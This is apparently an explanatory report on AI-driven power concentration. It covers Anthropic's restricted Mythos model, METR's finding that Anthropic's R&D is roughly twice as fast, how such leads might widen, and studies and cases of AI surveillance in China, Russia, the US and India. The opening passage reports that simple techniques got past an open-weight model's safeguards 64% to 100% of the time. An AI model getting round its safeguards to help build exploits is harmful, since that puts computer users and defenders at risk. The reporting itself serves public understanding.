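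The head start lasted less than six months from the announcement. By mid-September, GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, could also build complete exploits without human help. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic gains commercially when a rival's model looks dangerous, but the American government's AI testing centre published its own assessment that month and called GLM-5.3 the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities.

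Even so, one company decided who could use the best available tool for attacking and defending computers, and most of the launch partners it named were large American companies. After the preview, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. However, *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a personal page on mythos.one, relays Anthropic's description of Mythos 5.1 and the public Fable 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable declines risky requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to another model. If that is accurate, the public can use nearly all of the model's capabilities, which is very different from a few people keeping a more intelligent system for themselves.

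### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Mythos Preview is unusual because Anthropic told the public about it. Developers also use other models internally and say little about them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, got a partial view of Anthropic's internal models between August and October 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. They spent eleven weeks on the estimate, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

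The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

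METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause, but thinks other factors mattered when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI systems were speeding up Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. The systems could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by themselves.

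The strongest evidence is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR needs companies' goodwill to get this kind of access again. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment, but it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

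Anthropic's public statements gave outsiders a milder picture. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

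That threshold is part of Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected, rather than what it had observed in current models. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the observed progress was already enough.

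Neither ordinary market concentration nor the "normal technology" account predicts a sharp acceleration caused by AI, unlike concentrated chip ownership or a high market share. METR's finding therefore favours the scenarios with rapid AI progress more than most of the evidence so far. It matches only part of what those scenarios predict, because people still direct the research and METR is unsure how well progress on well-specified tasks carries over to messier work. It also does not show that Anthropic is pulling away from other developers, which may be speeding up too.

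### How faster research could widen a lead

Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the work of each researcher. Capabilities grow because developers use more training compute and because they find better methods. Call the two growth rates $g_c$ and $g_m$. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, growth from better methods has to rise by a factor of

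$$\frac{2(g_c+g_m)-g_c}{g_m}=2+\frac{g_c}{g_m}$$

This factor is 3 if compute and methods previously contributed equally, and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the factor, or 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. The two numbers are close, but both are very rough.

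Better AI speeds up the researchers who build the next generation of AI. Cotra writes that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year. Harder problems or a shortage of compute for experiments could slow this feedback loop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

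The lead grows only if the others can't accelerate too. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another and then doubles its pace. If the follower continues at the old pace, a year later its measured lag will be eight months, but it will need 16 months to reach the level the leader has by then. If both double their pace, the measured lag will fall to two months even though the gap in capability has not changed. So when all developers are speeding up, a shrinking lag doesn't prove that anyone is catching up.

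At least one rival seems to be using AI in the same way. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. Smaller developers can buy the leaders' public models to help with their own research, but the leaders' staff have better ones.

Two other feedback loops help whoever is ahead. A better model brings in revenue that pays for more compute, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Companies with many users can also train on their reactions. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls this kind of training the first clear technical area where closed developers could dominate open ones.

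However, copying a method usually costs less than discovering it. A follower that knows a method works can skip the failed experiments, and it can train its own model on a better model's answers. Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests that it takes imitation seriously. Employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them, and California, where many of the leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Developers also share suppliers, so several developers benefit when Nvidia or Google improves its chips. So far, these forces have kept followers within months of the public frontier.

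Automation could weaken some of the forces that help followers catch up. If AI systems did most of a company's research, fewer people would understand its methods and be able to take them to a rival. A leader that expected to gain from secrecy might also stop selling its newest models, so followers could no longer use them for research or imitate them.

### The internal frontier

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, so public tests would quickly reveal a strong new competitor. They would miss a developer that had moved far ahead and kept its progress secret. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, in which case the true lags are longer than those measured, by an unknown amount.

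When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, its progress no longer looks like a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have seen that pattern. METR's view of the unreleased models was incomplete because it did not have unrestricted access to them. It has also published no comparable assessment of Anthropic's competitors, so outsiders cannot say which company has the best internal model, or by how much.

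Even public models are becoming difficult to assess. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When several models get nearly every question right, a benchmark can no longer distinguish a small lead from a large one. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain METR's full report from Anthropic, by subpoena if necessary. That would at least let someone other than the company and its invited evaluators examine the redacted evidence.

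## Causal studies: does AI surveillance help rulers keep control?

A lead in AI matters politically if somebody can use it to control other people. Chinese police have been buying facial recognition for that purpose for over a decade, long enough for economists to measure some of the results. In *AI-tocracy*, one of the most detailed studies, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) find that local police buy more of the technology after unrest, that it weakens later outbreaks, and that its suppliers go on to produce more software.

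### Unrest, police purchases and the weather

Beraja and colleagues combined records of unrest, government purchases and software. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They then searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 between security agencies, mostly police, and facial-recognition companies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The software records list what 7,837 facial-recognition companies registered with the government.

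The records show that police buy more AI after unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city. When unrest rises by one standard deviation, the number of police AI contracts in the next three months rises by about 0.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies.

That correlation might not be causal, because a fast-growing city could have both more labour disputes and more money for police equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared each prefecture with itself over time and adjusted for local income, population and government revenue. They found that purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more just after it.

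They also used the weather to predict unrest, because police purchasing plans can't affect the weather. An algorithm picked the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest. One of the most useful was thunder in a prefecture on a day when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Police bought more AI even after unrest that the weather helped to bring about, which makes a hidden local trend a less likely explanation. With this method, the estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

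This method works only if weather affects purchases through unrest alone. A flood might also reduce tax revenue, for example, but controlling for revenue barely changed the result. Weather without unrest elsewhere did not predict purchases. The size of the effect is less certain. The calculation splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24, so the published figures are probably too high.

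### Does police AI reduce unrest?

Officials who buy AI after a protest presumably expect it to reduce unrest, but they could be wrong. Comparing places with more and less police AI would not show whether it does, because police buy it where they have already had unrest. Those places might still have more unrest than others even if the AI reduces it.

Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether the same kind of weather leads to less unrest where the police already have more AI. In simplified form, their model is

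$$\text{unrest}=\beta_1A+\beta_2W+\beta_3(W\times A)+\text{controls}$$

Here $A$ is the stock of AI that the police had bought by the previous quarter, and $W$ is the amount of unrest that the weather would normally bring. Both are in standard deviations from the average. The estimates are 0.918 for $\beta_2$ and −0.227 for $\beta_3$, so the effect of the weather on unrest is

$$0.918-0.227A$$

One standard deviation more police AI therefore weakens the effect of the weather by about 25%. A standard deviation of unrest is about 18.5 events per prefecture in three months. Weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest than average would bring about 17 extra events where the police have an average amount of AI, and about 13 where they have one standard deviation more. (Most prefectures have far fewer events than this, because unrest is concentrated in a few places.)

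The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Two of the four versions that Beraja and colleagues report are statistically significant at the 5% level, and the other two narrowly miss it.

The study found that police AI makes flare-ups of unrest smaller, not that it cuts total unrest by 25%. The estimate for $\beta_1$ is only −0.008, so extra AI makes almost no difference when the weather is average. In calm weather, the model predicts slightly more unrest where police have more AI, but that difference is not statistically significant.

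Unlike the weather, the stock of AI isn't close to random, so prefectures that bought a lot of it might simply have had better-run governments. As a placebo test, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals, schools and state banks. If good government explained the result, this AI should appear to calm unrest too. Its estimated effect was −0.044, about a fifth as large as that of police AI, and not statistically significant. Neither past unrest nor local leaders' chances of promotion explained the result, and allowing for police hiring hardly changed it.

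The placebo test makes the police explanation more plausible without proving it. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Police who buy AI after a protest might also recruit more informers, and a test that uses hospital purchases would not detect that.

Surveillance cameras had no clear effect on their own. Where police had bought both cameras and AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in the combination cut the weather's effect on unrest by more than half. But those prefectures also had more unrest in average weather, which suggests that the analysis has not fully corrected for the tendency to buy equipment for places that already had unrest.

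### What the suppliers gain

Beraja and colleagues then followed the companies. They call a contract politically motivated if a security agency signed it in a prefecture that had just had more unrest than the median. Two years after its first such contract, a company had produced about 10 more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. About half of these were for commercial customers. Companies also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large increase in an industry where few companies export.

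Any government contract might help a company grow, so the researchers compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. Police contracts led to almost 10 more products than the others. When the researchers also adjusted for the size of the company and the contract, the difference fell to 4 and was no longer statistically significant, although it was significant when they used weather to predict the unrest. Police spending may help companies partly through larger contracts, so adjusting for contract size could remove some of the real effect.

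These results suggest a loop in which unrest leads to police spending, spending leads to better AI, and better AI strengthens the government. Such a loop would matter for lock-in because it could make a regime's advantage grow by itself. Beraja and colleagues estimated the two halves of the loop separately, though. They counted new software products but did not test whether those products made the police more effective against later unrest. They also do not think that China's stability comes mainly from AI, or that its success in AI comes mainly from repression.

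### Hidden and displaced protests

Only about a quarter of the events in the GDELT data are protests. The rest are demands, such as calls for a policy change, and threats, such as threats to boycott. Beraja and colleagues found similar patterns in all three groups, and argue that Chinese censors have generally tolerated news of local unrest. But better surveillance might also help police stop news from getting out, in which case reported unrest would fall by more than actual unrest.

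*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer study presented at a conference in August 2026, uses much larger datasets. It covers 136,330 protests in China, and its authors located cameras by running image-recognition software on 8.2 million street photographs. This avoids a weakness of contract data. ChinaFile warns in its analysis of Chinese procurement notices that officials' purchases don't reliably show what they install or how well they use it.

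Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests. Protests were rarer within 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots, but some seemed to have moved 200 to 400 metres away. Cities that had bought facial recognition did have fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The study's explanation is that cameras make people avoid a particular street, while facial recognition lets the police identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows.

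The newer study's results on cameras and facial recognition match those of *AI-tocracy*, which is encouraging because the two studies measure protests differently. But the newer study's city-level result is an association, and purchases of facial recognition are not random. The earlier estimates also compare prefectures, so they would overstate how effective the AI was for the country as a whole if organisers moved from a prefecture with a lot of police AI to a neighbouring one with little.

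People can also change how they resist. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, by Hager and Krakowski, examines communist Poland, where the secret police used some Catholic priests as spies. The researchers treat the assignment of these priests to communities as close to random, and use it much as Beraja and colleagues use the weather. Communities with secret police officers had less sabotage but more protests. Hager and Krakowski (2024) later corrected three errors in the article. The results may not apply to software that can identify a face in a crowd, because Polish officers relied on informers. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that more surveillance always means less resistance.

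Randomised evidence is rare because governments seldom choose at random where to use surveillance. One exception comes from India, a democracy. *Facial Recognition Technology and Voter Turnout* (Allie, 2023) studied local elections in the state of Telangana, where officials had randomly chosen some polling stations to test facial recognition. Turnout was lower at those stations. Voters may have feared surveillance, but the equipment may also have caused delays or prevented fraudulent votes, and the pilot was small.

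### Exports to other governments

If AI surveillance helps rulers, selling it abroad could concentrate power in many countries at once. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for its sales of other advanced technologies. American exports did not favor autocracies and weak democracies in this way.

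Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy AI from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of a purchase that year by about 7 to 10 percentage points. Mature democracies did not buy more during unrest, and unrest did not increase imports of other advanced technologies from China. Arms imports from China followed a similar pattern to AI imports, which suggests that these governments were buying tools of control more generally.

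The effect on the buyers is much less clear. In autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, elections became less free and fair. Beraja and colleagues think the imports and the decline both probably resulted from a government's decision to tighten control, and they do not conclude that the AI caused the decline. Elections also became less free and fair in such countries that bought surveillance AI from the United States, though this finding is less certain.

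They also found that only 1 of the 21 countries that imported an above-median amount during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 others. This difference could be due to chance. If the six transitions had been spread at random over the 44 countries, the heavy importers would have had one or none about 11% of the time. Governments that bought a lot of surveillance during unrest may also have already been more determined to stay in power.

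Governments that buy Chinese surveillance technology may not get a system as strong as China's. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), an interview about a book on Chinese surveillance, attributes that strength to the combination of technology with the Communist Party's organisation. Buyers can use the hardware to improve their surveillance, but they can't import a disciplined party that reaches into neighbourhoods and workplaces.

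### From fewer protests to a lasting regime

Even if facial recognition in the streets greatly reduces protests, it may not make a ruler much harder to remove, because it does little to stop people inside the regime. Most authoritarian leaders lose power to such insiders, for example in coups, as Yoo and Moon (2025) note in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a ruler has a constant 5% chance of losing power each year, of which 1 percentage point comes from protests and 4 from everything else. The expected time in office is one divided by the annual risk:

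$$\frac{1}{0.04+0.01}=20\text{ years}$$

If AI reduced the risk from protests by a quarter, the ruler would last about 21 years on average. If it eliminated that risk, the average would be 25 years. That would be bad for the people living under the ruler, but even 25 years is far short of lock-in.

Protests and coups are often linked, although the calculation treats them as separate. Generals may abandon a ruler when crowds fill the capital, so preventing protests can also prevent some coups. A government might also use AI to watch its own officials, which would matter more for lock-in than watching protesters, but local police contracts contain little evidence about this.

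Past regimes have fallen despite extensive surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had files on millions of people, and the regime still collapsed in 1989. Krakowski writes in the Mail & Guardian that the places Poland's secret police watched most closely in the 1980s also had more strikes and rallies. The Polish communists lost power in 1989 too. AI might have helped these governments process what they collected. But they also faced economic failure and a Soviet Union no longer willing to send troops, and better surveillance would not have solved either problem.

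*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that there is also a limit on how accurately any system can pick out opponents. Somebody has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the system flags them. Suppose a city of a million people has 100 protest organisers, and the system catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. The police then have about 10,000 innocent suspects, and treating them as suspects can anger people who were not opponents before. A stricter threshold might reduce the false alarms to 100 but catch only 40 of the organisers.

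*The “Calibration Dilemma”*, a University of Georgia article summary, uses China's zero-COVID policy as an example. Monitoring systems flagged huge numbers of people as health risks, and the restrictions led to widespread unrest. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* reports that a man who hung a banner from a bridge helped start the best-known of these protests in 2022. The government soon dropped most of the restrictions. AI surveillance did not prevent the protests, but the Communist Party stayed in power.

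The dilemma may ease as AI improves. A more accurate system makes fewer errors at every threshold, and AI could investigate 10,000 suspects more cheaply than police officers can. False alarms also do a ruler less harm if the police respond with a quiet warning instead of an arrest.

Lower protest counts can be hard to interpret. The game-theory model in Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) predicts that governments will repress people earlier as technology makes protests easier to organise. A country with few protests might therefore have a contented population, or a government that is good at stopping protests before anyone hears of them. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright found that autocracies using digital repression face a lower risk of protest, according to Democracy Digest. That comparison between countries cannot separate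 the effect of the technology from the other strengths of the governments that use it.

### Newer systems and fewer police

The contracts in *AI-tocracy* date from 2013 to 2019, before police could use large language models to read messages and summarise them. China has since developed more ambitious systems. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* describes "city brains", which go beyond facial-recognition cameras. Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) examines leaked files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that makes censorship and monitoring equipment. The files describe a system that combines each person's internet traffic, location and social connections in a single profile. Such a system could find organisers who never show their faces at a protest, so the estimates in *AI-tocracy* may well understate what police can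 do now.

*AI-tocracy* found that police departments hired fewer people a year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This less noticed result may be more relevant to lock-in than the number of protests. In the lock-in scenarios, AI frees rulers from depending on people who might refuse orders, and hiring fewer police is a small step in that direction. Ordinary labour-saving technology would also be expected to reduce hiring. The police still needed officers to interpret the AI's output and make arrests, and those officers could refuse.

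## Country ratings and documented cases: where states use AI surveillance

Most causal studies of AI surveillance are about China. For other countries, the evidence consists of ratings, inventories of the tools each government has, and individual cases that journalists, courts and campaigners have documented. These sources show how far the technology has spread and sometimes how it affected a particular person, but they rarely show whether it made a ruler harder to remove.

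They also measure different things. A government can buy a facial-recognition system and never install it, or hardly use it. It can also use the system every day without harming anyone, for example to find missing children. Outsiders can often learn about a purchase from a contract or a supplier's advertising, but harm may come to light only if a victim goes to court, so the figures that cover the most countries are the least informative about harm.

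### Carnegie's inventory

The best-known inventory is the AI Global Surveillance Index of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. Of these, 64 had facial recognition and 52 had "smart policing", such as software that tries to predict crime. Fifty-six had "safe city" platforms, which feed data from cameras and other sensors across a city into a command centre.

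One full-time researcher and some volunteers compiled the index from news articles, company documents, academic work and reports by campaign groups. They accepted blog posts and other weak sources only if several of them agreed. They listed a country if they found documented evidence of any of the three kinds of system, so a country with a modest system in one city counted the same as China. Feldstein chose not to score how heavily each country used AI, because he thought there was too little information to do it without bias. He also counted lawful and unlawful surveillance alike and did not try to link the systems to harm.

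The index listed 51% of advanced democracies but only 37% of closed autocracies. It also listed 40 of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets (80%), compared with 35 of the other 126 (28%). A government's wealth may therefore predict whether it is listed better than its wish to repress people does.

When Feldstein updated the index in 2022, 97 countries had AI surveillance tools, and 52 of them were democracies, according to his *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*. The increase of 22 countries in three years may not all come from new adoption, because the updated index also covers software that monitors social media, and the researchers may have found older systems they had missed. Government agencies in 78 countries use facial recognition, according to a later Carnegie figure cited in Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests*.

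All these numbers are minimums. IPVM, a publication that covers the video-surveillance industry, argues in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that AI video surveillance was already far more widely available in 2019 than the index suggested, and that Feldstein underestimated the Chinese camera maker Hikvision. Availability doesn't establish government use, since shops and offices buy AI cameras too, but police can often obtain recordings from private cameras, which an inventory of government systems would miss.

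### Freedom on the Net 2026

Later ratings measure internet freedom, a broader subject than AI surveillance. The American non-profit Freedom House uses 21 questions to score countries from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more freedom. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, reports that internet freedom declined for the sixteenth year in a row. Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions got worse in 16 of the 38 countries Freedom House assessed and better in 8.

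Very little of that decline has to do with AI surveillance. Iran's score fell the most. During mass protests in January 2026, the Iranian authorities shut down almost the whole internet for 20 days, killed thousands of people and imprisoned about 50,000. After the United States and Israel attacked in February, the authorities cut most Iranians off again for about 88 days. In Russia, a new law lets the security service shut down the internet when the president decrees it. A government can do all of this without AI, but the Iranian government did need security forces willing to kill protesters.

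Vesteinsson's discussion of AI mainly covers laws on AI-generated content. India now requires platforms to remove content within three hours of an official's request, down from 36, under rules that also require labels on AI-generated material. In the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, authorities used a law against AI impersonation to arrest two journalists who had reported on a video accusing the governor of corruption. In both cases, the danger to free expression comes from officials who misuse a rule about AI.

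Age checks are closer to AI surveillance. By June 2026, 10 of the 38 countries had proposed, passed or introduced laws that require social media platforms or other non-pornographic services to check users' ages. Some platforms use software that estimates age from a photograph of the user's face. A bill in Turkey would send all such checks through a government identity system, which would link every social media account to a real name. Although the checks are meant to protect children, they could then help the police find anonymous critics of the president.

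The largest improvement was in Bangladesh, where a mass uprising ousted Sheikh Hasina in 2024 after years of extensive censorship and surveillance. Her government had often cut off the internet during protests, and the country has now had its first year without a shutdown since 2016. Her removal counts against the idea that digital repression alone makes a government permanent, although her government did not have the kind of AI that lock-in scenarios describe.

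The 2026 ratings are also less reliable than earlier ones. Freedom House assessed 72 countries in 2025 and found decline in 28 and improvement in 17. It paused coverage of 34 of them for 2026, so the drop from 28 declines to 16 does not show improvement. The share of countries in decline rose from 39% to 42%, but the two samples differ. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, explain that Freedom House lost much of its US government funding. Its staff now write summaries without the local researchers who used to help, and outside experts review only some of the countries.

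### Facial recognition at protests

*The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026), which the British campaign group Privacy International published in October, is the most useful recent collection on AI surveillance. It covers facial recognition, spyware, phone data extraction, social media monitoring and the interception of communications. Its case studies of facial recognition come from Brazil, the United Kingdom, and Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories.

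Police use facial recognition at protests both openly and in secret, according to *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*, a summary that Privacy International wrote for EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups. Police can scan a crowd live and stop people on a watch list, or record the protest and identify people afterwards. Even when the software finds no match, they can keep the image and search for the same face at the next protest.

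Some governments have also banned face coverings. These bans are easier to observe than software because they have to be public. Hong Kong introduced one in October 2019 after protesters began to hide their faces from cameras. Privacy International (2025) told a UN investigator that a new law in Kazakhstan explicitly prohibits clothing that impedes facial recognition in public places. Such laws are better evidence of a government's intentions than camera contracts are, because a government that only wanted to manage traffic would not need them.

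Images from protests also appear in criminal trials in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas, as Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court* documents. Defendants often cannot find out how the police collected the images or who has had access to them, which makes it hard to challenge a wrong match.

### China: a police database of foreigners

In the summer of 2026, a cybersecurity researcher found an unprotected police system from Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. The system tracked foreigners, including journalists and students, partly by recognising their faces. *紐時：中國設平台監控外籍人士 臉孔辨識系統追蹤動態* (2026), an article by Taiwan's national news agency, CNA, about a New York Times investigation, gives the system's name as roughly "dynamic control platform for overseas persons".

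*Kinas overvågning afsløret* (Madsen, 2026) reports that the system held people's passport numbers, phone numbers, hospital visits, hotel stays and religion. It also recorded seat numbers, and one journalist found their own photograph in it. *«Зашел на сайт — а там мое фото и номер паспорта»* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the system combined cameras and facial recognition with transport, medical and payment records into a single history of each person's life.

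These records matter more in combination than individually. A police officer who wanted both hotel and hospital records used to have to ask each institution for them. With a joined database, one officer can reconstruct a foreign journalist's week and perhaps work out whom the journalist met, without anyone at the hotel or hospital having a chance to object.

Little stops the police from doing this. China's Personal Information Protection Law applies to government bodies, but it lets them collect people's data without telling them when notice would interfere with official duties. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a foreigner who sued the police would be very unlikely to win. The leak resulted from bad security, not from an audit or a court order.

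CINA Radio's *How China’s Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the police used the Zhangjiakou database at all. News outlets in many countries covered the leak, but their stories are all based on the same exposed system, so they do not confirm one another. The leak is strong evidence that a Chinese police force could combine these records and much weaker evidence that it did so routinely.

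The effects are clearer in Xinjiang, where the government has combined biometric surveillance with social media monitoring to repress the whole region. Feldstein calls this an extreme case. The government also used mass detention and very large numbers of police, so it is hard to say how much the AI contributed.

### Russia: an arrest in the Moscow metro

The Russian case involves only one man, but a court examined the evidence. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin staged a one-man protest in the Moscow metro. The police took screenshots of photographs and a video of the protest on social media, and collected recordings from station cameras. A few days later they used live facial recognition to find him as he travelled on the metro, and arrested him.

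Glukhin complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights. The judges considered it especially intrusive to process his personal data with facial recognition over a peaceful protest that had endangered nobody. But the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the Russian government no longer carries out the court's judgments. The ruling changed nothing in Moscow, though it helps people who challenge facial recognition in the 46 countries that still belong to the Council.

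According to Privacy International's account of facial recognition at protests, the police have since gone further and used the technology to identify and arrest people who might be on their way to one. This would fit the finding from Chinese cities that facial recognition works mainly by letting police act early. Early arrests also make the technology's effect hard to document, because counts of protesters leave out people whom the police stop on the way.

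Both tactics depend on a camera network that the police can search centrally. Officials could build the same network for another purpose, such as catching thieves. The Moscow case therefore illustrates how quickly officials can turn an existing system against political opponents, without a new purchase that outsiders might notice.

### The United States: immigration enforcement and online activists

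US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, has bought 1,570 portable devices that identify people by their irises, fingerprints or faces. It gave the $25.1 million contract to Bi2 Technologies without competitive bidding, according to Mysterium VPN (2026), which sells privacy software and so benefits when people worry about surveillance. Agents can use the devices to search more than five million booking, arrest and prison records from 47 states, along with driver's licence and number-plate data.

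Other systems help officials decide whom to look for. Amnesty International (2026) says technology from Palantir and Babel Street threatens pro-Palestinian student protesters and migrants. Babel Street's Babel X searches and analyses social media posts. Palantir's ImmigrationOS combines government records to help ICE choose whom to deport and keep track of who has left.

Privacy International told the UN investigator that the government had used AI to search the social media accounts of visa holders who protested against the war in Gaza, and had apparently revoked at least 600 visas as a result by early April 2025. That figure may include students who lost their visas for other reasons, such as a criminal record, because the newspaper headline that Privacy International cites gives the number of student visas revoked but not how officials selected the students.

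Citizens are under surveillance too. Vesteinsson reports that federal law enforcement extensively monitored online activists organising against ICE's presence in Minnesota, and prosecuted online journalists who covered the protests. He does not say which software the agents used or whether it involved AI. The United States scored 73 in Freedom on the Net 2026, the same as the year before and four points above the "partly free" category.

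Legal checks are much stronger in America than in China or Russia, although they often work slowly. People can sue, and judges can order the government to stop. Civicus Monitor's *International students win ruling over pro-Palestine speech*, an update on the summer of 2026, records one such success. Congress can also change the law, as it did in 1978 when it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act after the government had spied on civil rights activists and other protesters. The act set rules for some electronic surveillance. But a student who has already left the country may gain little from a ruling a year later, and others may have stopped posting in the meantime.

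ICE's devices also matter for power concentration because they give one federal agency information from many separate authorities. A sheriff who disagrees with a deportation campaign can refuse to help with arrests, but that refusal has less effect if agents already have the county's jail records on a handheld scanner.

### India: vans that scan a crowd

India elects its governments, and its police use facial recognition on a large scale. In 2026, leaked exam papers set off mass protests by young people, who complained that some students had gained an unfair advantage. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12* describes how police sent in vans with 360-degree cameras. Software in the vans scanned the crowds and alerted officers when a face matched one in a police database.

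The significance of a match depends on who is in the database. If the database contained only people wanted for violent crimes, the vans would be a fairly ordinary police tool. If it also contained people the police had photographed at earlier protests, each demonstration would make it easier to identify people at the next. Protesters cannot tell which kind of database the police are using, and this uncertainty may keep some of them at home.

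Activists are contesting the police's use of this technology, and there are two court cases, one in the Delhi High Court. India's 2023 data-protection law gives them limited help because it lets the central government exempt government bodies that it names. The protests went ahead despite the vans, but no study has measured whether the vans reduced attendance.

Feldstein quotes research that Indian police regularly use facial recognition in sweeps that often target poor neighbourhoods with many Muslims and migrants from northern India. Surveillance of this kind can continue after an elected government loses office, because the people it harms most are often a minority of voters.

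### Courts, legislatures and regulators

Courts and regulators have stopped some deployments, mostly in democracies. The British Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used automated facial recognition unlawfully, as *In Focus Facial Recognition Tech Stories* (2021) notes. The judges objected that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watch list and where to use the cameras. They did not rule out the technology, and the force resumed using it after rewriting its rules.

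British police have since expanded their use of facial recognition in less visible ways. In August 2025, Privacy International's *Policing and technology* reported a steep rise in secret searches of passport and immigration databases by police. Most people in those databases gave the government their photograph to travel, not because the police suspected them of anything. Courts can rule on these searches only if someone challenges them, and people rarely challenge a search they don't know about.

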